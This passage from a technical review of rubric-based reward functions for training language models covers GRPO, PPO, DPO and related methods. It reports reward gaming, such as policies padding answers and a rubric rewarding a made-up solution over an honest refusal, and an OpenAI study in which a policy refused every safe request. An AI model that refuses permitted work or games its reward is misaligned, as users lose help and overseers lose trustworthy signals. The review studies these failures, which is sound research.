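| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The strict gate did worse than the plain sum, probably because a single mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removed credit that the response deserved. This seems to conflict with the success of grouping in medicine, but the difference may come from the judging. A ProRubric judge assesses each group as a whole, while the strict gate combines separate verdicts from a judge with only 8 billion parameters.

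The choice of dependencies between criteria affects the results. On HealthBench with the Qwen policy, connecting the criteria at random scored 55.8, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7, while the proper graph scored 62.9. Writing each criterion's prerequisites into its text, while keeping the weighted sum, raised the average over both policies and all three tests from 66.5 to 70.2. GEAR reached 73.3, so rewording the criteria alone achieved more than half of its gain.

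GEAR also withholds credit that it should give. In human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, compared with 23% for the strict gate. When measured automatically, the figures were only 27% and 19%. Two annotators checked 180 of the graph's dependencies and judged 92% valid, but nobody measured how many real dependencies the graph left out. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, such as a notice that needs either a phone number or a web address.

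The main results come from scoring policies against rubrics, which the ProRubric study calls coverage. Lv and colleagues also report a blind human comparison in which people preferred GEAR's responses to the weighted sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. The raters judged how well a response fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would consider it correct. It is unclear whether GEAR would prevent the loss of appropriateness that weighted sums caused in medicine.

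### Verdicts as evidence of a hidden quality

The formulas so far treat a verdict as points that a response has earned or lost. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat it as evidence of the response's quality. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it is used to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers, allowing for how hard the questions were. Rubric Response Theory (RRT) replaces the student with the response and the questions with the criteria.

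Each response has a hidden quality $z$, and the probability that it meets criterion $i$ is

$$P(v_i = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_i(z - b_i)\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_i$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_i$ says how sharply the chance rises around that point. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts together, given a prior belief that most responses are near zero:

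$$R = \arg\max_z \left[\,\sum_i \log P(v_i \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and training keeps updating it with new verdicts.

Suppose a notice is judged on only the last two kettle criteria, which each have a weight of 1. Naming the model has a difficulty of 0, and avoiding marketing language has a difficulty of 2, perhaps because the policy learned to write from advertisements. A notice of quality 0 would meet the first criterion 50% of the time and the second about 2% of the time. If one notice names the model but contains marketing language, and another avoids marketing language but doesn't name the model, a weighted sum gives both the same credit. With $a_i$ and $\sigma$ set to 1, RRT gives the first notice about 0.4 and the second about 0.6, because meeting the harder criterion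 is stronger evidence of quality.

This makes ties between rollouts rarer. Across the datasets and policies that Yazdani and colleagues examined, RRT produced 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than rubric points. The effect on the trained policies was less consistent. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average share of rubric points earned rose from 70.0% before training to 73.8% with the weighted sum and 75.5% with RRT. RRT also led by 1.7 percentage points on the share of criteria met for this policy, but on that measure it trailed the weighted sum by 0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B and led by only 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so even the larger gain needs replication.

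The model also helps decide which criteria to check when judging all of them costs too much. A criterion that every notice meets, or that none does, reveals little about which notice is better. The information that a verdict gives about quality is

$$I_i(z) = \frac{a_i^2\,\phi(u_i)^2}{P_i(1-P_i)}, \qquad u_i = a_i(z-b_i)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $P_i$ is the probability of meeting the criterion. For a notice of quality 0, the model-name criterion gives about 0.64 and the marketing criterion about 0.13, so the judge should check the model name first. After each check, RRT re-estimates the quality of the rollouts and picks the next criterion. With half the criteria judged, the trained policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum with every criterion judged. On the medical and science data, this cut the time per training step by 24% to 29% compared with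 full judging under RRT.

RRT assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, so a better response is more likely to meet each one. Rubrics often contain trade-offs that break this assumption. For example, a more detailed kettle notice is more likely to name the model but less likely to stay within 100 words. Meeting any further criterion also raises the reward, so RRT can still encourage the kind of padding that the weighted sum did.

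The RRT reward doesn't use the rubric's weights. The kettle warning has a weight of 5 because people could get hurt, but RRT replaces that judgement with an estimate of how much the warning reveals about the rest of the notice. If most notices include the warning, leaving it out will lower the estimated quality, but by an amount based on that estimate rather than on a safety expert's judgement.

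## What PPO, GRPO and other training methods do with the reward

Combining the verdicts usually produces one number for each rollout, whichever formula is used. The training algorithm then uses that number to adjust the policy's probabilities. PPO and GRPO share most of this calculation. Both work on tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model writes one at a time.

### The clipped objective

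Both algorithms sample some rollouts and then adjust the policy in small steps to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)-\beta D_t\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Yazdani and colleagues give this form for GRPO, and PPO uses the same clipped term. $L$ is the number of tokens in the rollout, $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout.

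Suppose the policy gave the word "stop" a probability of 30% when it wrote a kettle notice with a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 33% makes the ratio 1.1 and increases the objective. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a common setting, the objective stops increasing at 36%, where the ratio reaches 1.2. If the notice had a negative advantage, lowering the probability would increase the objective only until it reached 24%. Clipping keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the policy too much, because those rollouts are poor evidence about a policy that writes very differently.

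The last term is the KL penalty. It compares the policy with a fixed reference model, normally the one from which fine-tuning started. Yazdani and colleagues estimate it for each token as

$$D_t = r_t - \log r_t - 1,\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 60% and the reference model gives it 30%, then $r_t$ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19 before multiplication by $\beta$. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities match. Clipping limits the change from one batch, while the KL penalty limits the total change over the run. Some developers leave the penalty out. The main medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had none, so nothing in their objective pulled the policy back towards the untrained model.

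### Where the baseline comes from

PPO, which dates from 2017, usually trains a second network alongside the policy. This value model reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the final reward. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is the reward minus the prediction made just before that token:

$$A_t = R - V(x, y_{<t})$$

For example, the value model might predict 0.5 for the kettle prompt before the policy has written anything. Notice C, which receives a reward of 0.8, then starts with an advantage of 0.3. If the prediction rises to 0.7 once the notice contains the warning, the tokens after the warning have an advantage of only 0.1. PPO can therefore give different parts of a response different amounts of credit. But it learns how to assign that credit only from the final reward, and the credit is no more accurate than the value model's predictions.

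GRPO has no value model. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Every token in rollout $i$ has the same advantage, $A_i$. Calculating the advantage this way saves the memory and computation that a value model needs, but the policy must generate several responses to every prompt.

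The four kettle notices have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Their advantages are 0 for A, 0 for B, +1.41 for C and −1.41 for D. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of rollouts, which would give +1.22 for C and −1.22 for D and leave A and B at zero.

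The update therefore makes the wording of C more probable and that of D less probable, and the model learns nothing from A or B. Only B contains the safety warning, but the weighted sum gave A and B the same score, so the update can't favor B over A. PPO has the same problem, because A and B start from the same prediction and end with the same reward.

A scalar reward model can add an arbitrary constant to every score for a prompt. GRPO's baseline removes this constant, and GRPO also removes any common scaling of the rewards if $\delta$ is negligible. PPO's baseline is a value model that has to learn the constant, and until it does, the error enters the advantages.

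It is hard to say which algorithm suits rubric rewards better. Feng and colleagues say their rubric reward is compatible with PPO, but they tested it with GRPO and a method for diffusion models. Several other rubric studies also used GRPO, whereas Malik and colleagues tested scalar models with PPO. Comparing these results would mix the effect of the reward with that of the algorithm.

### Ties and small differences

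GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group. If all four kettle notices earned 0.8, every advantage would be zero, and only the KL penalty would affect the update for that prompt. PPO would still reinforce all four if its value model had predicted 0.6, but it wouldn't favour one over another.

Rubric rewards tie easily because they have few possible values. Five yes/no verdicts can form 32 patterns, but the kettle weights turn these into only 11 different rewards. Yazdani and colleagues found that, in groups of eight rollouts, a weighted sum tied 5.8% of pairs on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. Coarser rewards tie more often. When the ProRubric study merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing group, every rollout received the same reward in about two thirds of the rollout groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO for tasks with right and wrong answers, discards prompts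 whose rollouts all succeed or all fail and samples others instead. Training with rubric rewards could also discard prompts whose rollouts all tie, but only after the judge has scored them.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem by hiding how large the differences in reward were. Suppose three notices earn 0.8 and a fourth earns 0.7 because it contains a line of marketing. The first three each get an advantage of +0.58, and the fourth gets −1.73. The advantages would be the same if three notices were perfect and the fourth met no criterion.

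Scalar models rarely produce ties, so this division affects them more. Four nearly identical notices might score 1.21, 1.20, 1.22 and 1.19. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +0.45, −0.45, +1.34 and −1.34, almost as large as those for the four very different notices. A rubric would probably score the four notices the same, so they would not change the policy. The scalar model's differences are useful if they reflect real but slight variations in style, but if they are noise, the policy trains on noise at nearly full strength. A judge whose scores are averages of many samples falls in between, with fewer ties but more noise than plain yes/no verdicts.

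Some developers leave out the division. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) names Dr.GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples. Without it, the kettle advantages would be 0, 0, +0.3 and −0.3, while those of the four nearly identical notices would be at most 0.015 in size. This restores the difference between large and small gaps, but notices A and B still tie.

### Standardising each criterion separately

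Liu, Dong and colleagues trace part of the problem to the order of operations. GRPO users normally add several rewards and then standardise the total. Suppose there are two yes/no rewards and two rollouts. If one rollout earns neither reward, the other has the same advantage, 0.71, whether it earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward across the group first and then adds the results:

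$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{v_{ik}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $v_{ik}$ is rollout $i$'s score on reward $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. The rollout that earns both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41, twice that of a rollout that earns only one. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

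GDPO doesn't preserve every difference between rollouts, however. In one of the paper's examples, the first two rollouts earn only one of two rewards and the third earns only the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and so does GDPO when the rewards have equal weights, although the paper claims otherwise. Each rollout's two standardised rewards are equal and opposite, so they cancel.

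The fourth column of this table shows the values before the batch step when each kettle criterion is treated as a separate reward, weighted by its share of the ten points. In the last column, the other four criteria earn credit only if the notice contains the warning.

| Notice | Reward | GRPO on the weighted sum | Each criterion standardised | Standardised, with credit conditional on the warning |
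|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all but the warning) | 0.5 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.67 |
| B (only the warning) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.06 | +0.33 |
| C (warning, phone number, length) | 0.8 | +1.41 | +0.60 | +1.02 |
| D (only the phone number) | 0.2 | −1.41 | −0.60 | −0.67 |

Separate standardisation breaks the tie between A and B, but in favour of A, the notice without the warning, because dividing by $\sigma_k$ changes the weights. Half the notices contain the warning, so that criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for a yes/no verdict. Only A avoids marketing language, so that criterion has a standard deviation of 0.43, and dividing by a smaller number makes it count for more. The distortion grows with the size of the group. If one notice in 16 avoids marketing language and half contain the warning, the marketing criterion counts for about twice as much relative to the warning criterion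 as their weights imply.

POW3R and DIVA adjust the weights in the opposite direction. POW3R raises the weight of criteria that separate the current rollouts well, and DIVA weights criteria by how much their scores vary. In the kettle example, multiplying each criterion's weight by the variance of its verdicts gives B 1.25 points and A 1.0. Yazdani and colleagues compare both methods with their own reward. In their tests, the average share of rubric points was 73.8% with plain GRPO, 74.7% with POW3R and 73.1% with DIVA, each from a single training run. Those gaps are too small to show that either adjustment matters much.

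Liu, Dong and colleagues found that weights alone often fail to prioritise one reward over another that is much easier to earn, because the policy learns to earn the easy one whatever the weights. They recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, much like a gate on the kettle warning. The last column of the table shows the result, with B well ahead of A. In their maths experiments, making the reward conditional improved the higher-priority goal more than increasing its weight did.

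The tests of GDPO covered tool use, maths and programming. On tool use, which rewarded correct calls and correct format, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both over five runs. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO on correctness but never learned the format reliably. On AIME, a maths competition, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for one model and 2.3% for another, and more of its answers stayed within the length limit.

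These experiments used two or three rewards, far fewer than the criteria in a 30-item rubric. In a long rubric, most criteria don't distinguish the rollouts. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every rollout in a group, and these contribute nothing after standardisation. The weight then falls on the remaining criteria, some of which only one rollout meets or misses, perhaps because the judge made a mistake. *APE* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts for image generators, comes closer to a rubric. It replaces GRPO with GDPO when a vision-language model scores several test points in each image.

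### Credit for steps and tokens

Separate standardisation still gives every token in a response the same advantage. If notice C has a good warning followed by a line of marketing, the update makes both more probable. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this happens in maths. They had each reasoning step judged in 1,000 Qwen3-8B solutions. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and a single reward for the whole solution would reinforce them. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and such a reward would discourage them.

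Their method, SRaR, asks the judge to name the step to which each criterion applies. A criterion can describe good standard reasoning, a known error or an exceptional insight, and each type has a fixed budget. The budget for standard reasoning is 0.8, so if a rubric has four such criteria, each is worth 0.2. The budget for errors is −1.0, so each of two possible errors costs 0.5. A step that satisfies one standard criterion and commits one error scores −0.3. SRaR then standardises these scores across rollouts, comparing second steps with second steps and so on, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer:

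$$A_{i,t}=\frac{R^{\text{ans}}_i-\mu}{\sigma+\delta}+\tilde d_{k(t),i}$$

Here $R^{\text{ans}}_i$ combines the correctness of the answer with a small format reward, and $\tilde d_{k(t),i}$ is the standardised score of the step that contains token $t$.

SRaR raised average accuracy by 3.57 points over a single rubric reward for Qwen3-8B and by 2.75 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. On AIME 2025, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, and the share that kept rewriting and rechecking earlier steps fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. Xie and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the rubric score never enters the baseline for the answer, a rollout can't inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. The formula still adds the step score to the advantage, so a step with undeserved credit still gains from it. The method also compares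 steps by their position, although the second step of one solution may do something quite different from the second step of another. It suits maths better than kettle notices, which have neither numbered steps nor an answer key.

Other methods assign credit to individual tokens. *CoCA* (2026) splits each response's advantage into positive and negative shares, one for each criterion, that add up to the original advantage. When the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts, the simplest split compares each verdict with the group's average for that criterion. The zero advantage of Notice A then consists of −1.18 for the missing warning and +1.18 for the other four criteria together. Under ordinary GRPO the policy would learn nothing from this response, but with the split it can.

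CoCA selects the tokens that receive a share by running the policy on the same response twice, with and without the criterion in its instructions, and finding the tokens whose probabilities change. If the criterion requires a phone number, the digits should become more probable when it is included. This takes extra passes through the network, but the policy doesn't have to generate a new response. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to rate how relevant each token is to a criterion, uses the ratings to compute token-level advantages, and combines these with an advantage for the whole response. It reports better instruction following than all its baselines.

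All these methods have difficulty penalising omissions. If a notice includes marketing language, they can penalise those words, but a missing warning has no words to penalise. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents that carry out long tasks by running code, has the same difficulty. It asks a language model which steps caused each criterion to pass or fail, and the model must name at least one step even when the failure is an omission. A step counts as a cause if changing or removing it would have changed the verdict. The model judges this from a summary of the steps, so its answer is a plausible explanation that has not been tested by experiment.

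### Training on pairs with DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses rubric scores without any reinforcement-learning loop. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, score both, and label the one with the higher score as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The policy then trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

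This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a scalar reward model, with each score replaced by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The function $\sigma$ again turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. At the start, the policy matches the reference model, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap grows to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

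The four kettle notices give five usable pairs, with C preferred to each of the others and A and B each preferred to D. A and B tie, so they can't form a pair. The pairs "C over A" and "C over D" carry the same label, although the reward gap is twice as large in the second. DPO therefore discards the size of the gap and the individual verdicts, unless developers use them to decide which pairs to keep.

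Training on preference pairs scored in advance takes less compute, because the judge doesn't have to run during training. Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback uses this approach. But the pairs become out of date as the policy changes. If the policy starts to pad its answers halfway through training, no new judgement will penalise or reward the padding, because all the scores come from responses collected earlier.

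### DiffusionNFT for image generators

Some image generators produce an image as a sequence of tokens, and GRPO works on them as it does on text models. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over several steps. The probability of the finished image is hard to compute, so developers can't easily calculate the ratio $\rho_t$. Some developers adapt GRPO by adding randomness to each step, which makes the step's probability computable. DiffusionNFT doesn't use these probabilities.

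It starts like GRPO, by generating a group of images for one prompt and scoring them. It then converts each reward to a number between 0 and 1:

$$q=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\mu}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

$Z$ sets the scale. If four images had the same rewards as the kettle notices and $Z$ were 0.6, their values of $q$ would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25.

Next, the method adds noise to each image and trains the network to predict the direction $u$ that relates the image to the noise, which is how many diffusion models learn in the first place. The loss has one term that pulls the network towards the image and one that pushes it away:

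$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,q\,\|f^{+}-u\|^2+(1-q)\,\|f^{-}-u\|^2\,\big]$$

$$f^{+}=(1-b)f_{\text{old}}+b f_\theta,\qquad f^{-}=(1+b)f_{\text{old}}-b f_\theta$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the current network's prediction, $f_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the network that generated the images, and $b$ is a positive constant. The minus sign in $f^{-}$ makes the second term push $f_\theta$ away from $u$. When an image's $q$ is 0.75, the pull toward $u$ is three times as strong as the push away from it. When $q$ is 0.5, the two cancel at the start of the update, so images with average rewards provide no training signal, like notices A and B under GRPO.

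Feng and colleagues train their token-based generators with GRPO. They train Qwen-Image and FLUX with DiffusionNFT, using groups of 24 images. In both cases the reward $q$ is the average of ten yes/no verdicts, so an image with the wrong number of kettles can get the same reward as one with a misspelled label.

### Self-distillation without a judge

Rubric-guided self-distillation (RGSD) uses no reward. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model answers much better when it can read the rubric. On medical prompts, Qwen2.5-7B met 33% of the weighted criteria without the rubric and 78% with it. RGSD trains the model so that its answers without the rubric become more like its answers with the rubric.

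The method uses two copies of the model. The student reads only the prompt and writes one response. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, reads the prompt, the rubric and the student's response. At each token, it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to every possible next token. The student then trains to match them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,\mathcal{R},y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

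Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric, $T$ is the length of the response, and $D$ is a clipped Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. After the words "If you own this kettle," the student might assign a higher probability to "call", while the teacher, given a rubric that treats the warning as most important, assigns a higher probability to "stop". The update makes the student more likely to produce "stop" at that point. The student therefore gets guidance at every token, whereas GRPO uses one number for the whole response. However, no formula applies the rubric's weights, and the method produces no list of verdicts to inspect.

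Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD with GRPO on four Qwen models. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini as its judge. GPT-5.4 graded the results. The table shows the average gain over the untrained models in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| Test | GRPO | RGSD |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medicine | +7.1 | +8.8 |
| HealthBench | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| RubricHub, science | +2.9 | +3.5 |
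| ResearchQA | +6.1 | +6.3 |

RGSD and GRPO perform similarly overall. RGSD's advantage in medicine comes entirely from held-out prompts of the kind it trained on, while GRPO does better on HealthBench, which neither method used for training. Most results come from single runs, and the researchers treat differences below one point as ties. They also found that GRPO can outperform RGSD when GRPO has a stronger judge.

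RGSD needed no judge calls, while GRPO needed about a million over five passes through the medical data. For Qwen2.5-7B, RGSD also reached its best quality with responses about half as long as GRPO's. However, the student learns only part of what the teacher can do. RGSD raised Qwen2.5-7B's medical score by 11.9 points, roughly a quarter of the 45 points the model gained when given the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, however, found that self-distillation with the rubric in the teacher's instructions lowered the average over seven benchmarks by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 points for Qwen3-8B, while GRPO with a weighted sum raised both averages by more than six points. The study attributes this to the smaller amount of text it generated for self-distillation, so the comparison is uneven.

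*Rethinking Reward Supervision* replaced the proper rubrics with generic, random, noisy or shortened ones, and the student still outperformed the untrained model in every case. The paper suggests that the teacher made up for bad criteria by using the reference answer, which it could also read. If so, a gain from this kind of training is weak evidence that the student has learned the criteria.

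## Reading, combining and changing the reward

Training usually turns a rubric's verdicts into one number, but developers can save the verdicts and read them later. With a scalar reward model, they have only the scores to read. The claim that rubric rewards are more interpretable is based on this difference. Advocates also expect rubric rewards to be easier to change and to combine with other rewards, because they are made of separate written parts.

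### What a log of verdicts adds

The average reward for kettle notices can rise by 0.1 because half of the notices gain a phone number, or because a fifth of them gain the safety warning. The average alone doesn't show which change occurred, but a count of verdicts for each criterion does.

Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, used rubric rewards to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They had 402 prompts with detailed instructions, and experts had written yes/no criteria for each prompt, 7.4 on average. They trained on 321 of the prompts and used the other 81 to monitor progress, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. By step 25, the average score on the 81 prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion had risen from 21 to 30.

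The verdicts show that the policy improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while it still failed some about content and facts. A developer who wanted more accurate answers could see from this that the training had mostly improved something else. The breakdown is rough, though, because the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword and examined only four groups of rollouts at each checkpoint.

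The overall gain is uncertain too. Rao and Callison-Burch picked step 25 because it had the highest score on the same 81 prompts. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the average rose only from 0.772 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses from 25 to 26.

Training continued after step 25, and by step 45 the score had fallen to 0.629, well below its starting value. Response length had no steady trend, the policy stayed close to the original model, and format compliance was stable, so these usual warning signs don't explain the fall. The policy's word choices did become much less varied. Verdicts can show which criteria a policy has stopped meeting, but finding out why takes other evidence.

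The same researchers also used verdicts to improve an agent without training it. They had Llama 3.1 8B review ten scientific papers with a one-line instruction. Gemini-3-Flash checked the reviews against ten criteria, then rewrote the instruction based on the criteria they failed. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but that average doesn't show that the share of reviews meeting the conciseness criterion fell from 100% to 50%, or that 40% to 60% of reviews still contained invented details.

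Some training methods use the record of failed criteria automatically. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy guidance on criteria that it repeatedly misses early in training, then lets it explore without that guidance. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the capability they test and directs extra learning to the weaker capabilities. It reports gains of up to 7.43 points over the starting policy on science questions. Neither method would work with a plain scalar reward, which doesn't identify which criteria a response failed.

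### Where readable criteria fall short

A person reading "Gives the phone number: met" may still not know why the judge marked it as met. The notice may contain the right number, or the judge may have accepted a fax number. The judge's explanation may be a rationalisation, so someone has to check the notice.

Whole-rubric scoring removes even this starting point because it doesn't record which criteria the notice met. Scoring criteria in groups records one verdict per group. In medicine, the rewards that judged criteria jointly did less damage than the weighted sum of separate verdicts, so developers face a choice between limiting damage and keeping a detailed record. They could run separate checks on a sample of rollouts just for the log, but those verdicts would not be the ones that produced the reward.

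The criteria can also be wrong. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a programming request that can't be fulfilled as stated. The human-written rubric requires the response to acknowledge this. The model-written rubric checks for features such as particular software libraries, so it penalises an honest refusal for "missing code" and rewards a made-up solution. An expert who read this rubric before training could spot the mistake. A preference model with the same fault would also score the made-up solution higher, but its developers would have no written criteria to correct.

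A rubric's failure to capture overall quality is harder to notice when each criterion is reasonable. An expert could understand every verdict and still be misled about which response was better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites JudgmentBench, a 2026 test on legal tasks that compared two ways of recovering a known quality ranking of responses. Rankings from rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the known ranking, where 1 is complete agreement, while rankings from direct comparisons of two responses reached 0.91.

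### Explaining a scalar reward model

A scalar model gives a score without reasons, but people can test what affects the score by changing the response and scoring it again. If deleting the phone number from a kettle notice lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.9, the phone number added 0.3 to that notice's score. It may add more or less in another notice, and the tester has to think of checking the phone number in the first place.

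In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used this kind of comparison to diagnose why a policy refused every safe request in their test set. The policy was trained with a reward model whose training data included human comparisons of responses to risky and borderline requests. For safe requests, that reward model gave helpful answers and refusals almost the same average score, so a policy could earn nearly as much by refusing as by helping.

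The policy refused everything because the reward model's training comparisons included too few bad refusals. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These safety comparisons made up 1% of all its training data. The researchers replaced one response to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained a second reward model, which no longer led the policy to refuse everything. They ran the score comparison only after the policy had failed, although it was easy to run.

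Reward models that score attributes separately provide more information than those that give only a single score. With ArmoRM, a developer can calculate how much helpfulness or coherence contributed to the overall score. But if a kettle notice scores 0.6 for helpfulness, the developer can't tell from that number whether the missing phone number or the tone lowered it.

Researchers can also look for patterns of activity in the network that accompany a property such as politeness. If suppressing a pattern lowers the score, that is stronger evidence that the pattern affects the score than its presence in polite responses. But "politeness" is the researcher's label, and the same pattern may also respond to formal language or to length. Developers can use an attribute or an internal pattern to form a hypothesis about the score, whereas anyone can reproduce a weighted sum of verdicts exactly.

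### Adding rules to a scalar reward model

Mu and colleagues kept a scalar reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness and added a second, rule-based reward to handle refusals. Their method, Rule-Based Rewards (RBR), is an early example of a hybrid reward, and its separate parts make it a good test of composability.

The rules use short statements that a language model can check, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". The judge returns the probability that each statement is true. Other features estimate which of five classes a response belongs to, from ideal to containing disallowed content. The total reward for prompt $x$ and response $y$ is

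$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the scalar model's score, $\phi_i$ is one of these probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight.

It is hard to choose weights on a suitable scale when one of the rewards is a scalar model's score, because those scores have no fixed range. Suppose the model gives 2.0 to kettle notice A, which has no warning, and 1.2 to notice C, which has one. Adding 0.5 for the warning leaves A ahead, while adding 100 makes the warning outweigh everything else. Yes/no verdicts all have the same range, so a rubric can combine a program that counts words with a judge that looks for a warning without adjusting either.

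Mu and colleagues solve this by fitting the weights to ranked examples. For each prompt, a model writes four responses of known quality, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that provides the forbidden content. The fitting procedure then lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_r) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_c)\big)$$

averaged over pairs in which $y_c$ should rank above $y_r$. With a weight of 1 for the warning, notice C has a total of 2.2 and A has 2.0, so the order is right but the loss is still 0.8. It reaches zero at a weight of 1.8, when C leads by a full point. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes. A developer who switches to another scalar model can therefore fit them again at little cost.

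The table shows results for medium-sized policies. The second column gives the share of responses without disallowed content, the third gives the share of safe requests that the policy didn't refuse, and the last gives the share of refusals that follow the style the rules describe. Judging by the study's main results, the published table swaps the headings of the first two measures, so the columns here are labeled to match those results.

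| Reward | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Ideal refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model alone | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness model and rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules alone on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Model with human safety comparisons | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| The same model and rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |

Adding the rules to the helpfulness model changed refusals a great deal and increased unnecessary refusals only slightly. In larger policies, scores on four general tests of knowledge and language stayed within about 1.5 points of those without the rules. The rules also largely corrected the overcautious model in the fourth row, though it lost some of its safety. This is a good result for composability, which requires that an added part change what it should and little else.

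On safety prompts, the rules worked almost as well without the scalar model (third row), so the hybrid looks less necessary, though this may be because refusals are easy to describe. The scalar model would matter more in essay writing, where Mu and colleagues suggest combining a rule against slang with a preference model that judges overall coherence. They didn't test this.

The same judge supplied the training reward and these measurements, so its mistakes could inflate the results. Researchers on the team therefore labelled responses from the larger policies without knowing which policy had produced them. They found that 97.3% of the RBR policy's responses contained no disallowed content and that it answered 97.0% of safe requests. The corresponding figures for the policy trained with human safety comparisons were 100% and 84.7%.

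More recent hybrids mix programs and judges within one rubric. Yu and colleagues decide for each criterion whether a program or a judge gives the verdict. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses only the prompt to produce a rubric and short programs that check the prompt's hard constraints. It argues that this combination gives more consistent gains than rubrics alone, and part of its evidence is a comparison with a model from the largest early experiment in combining rubrics.

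### When criteria pull against each other

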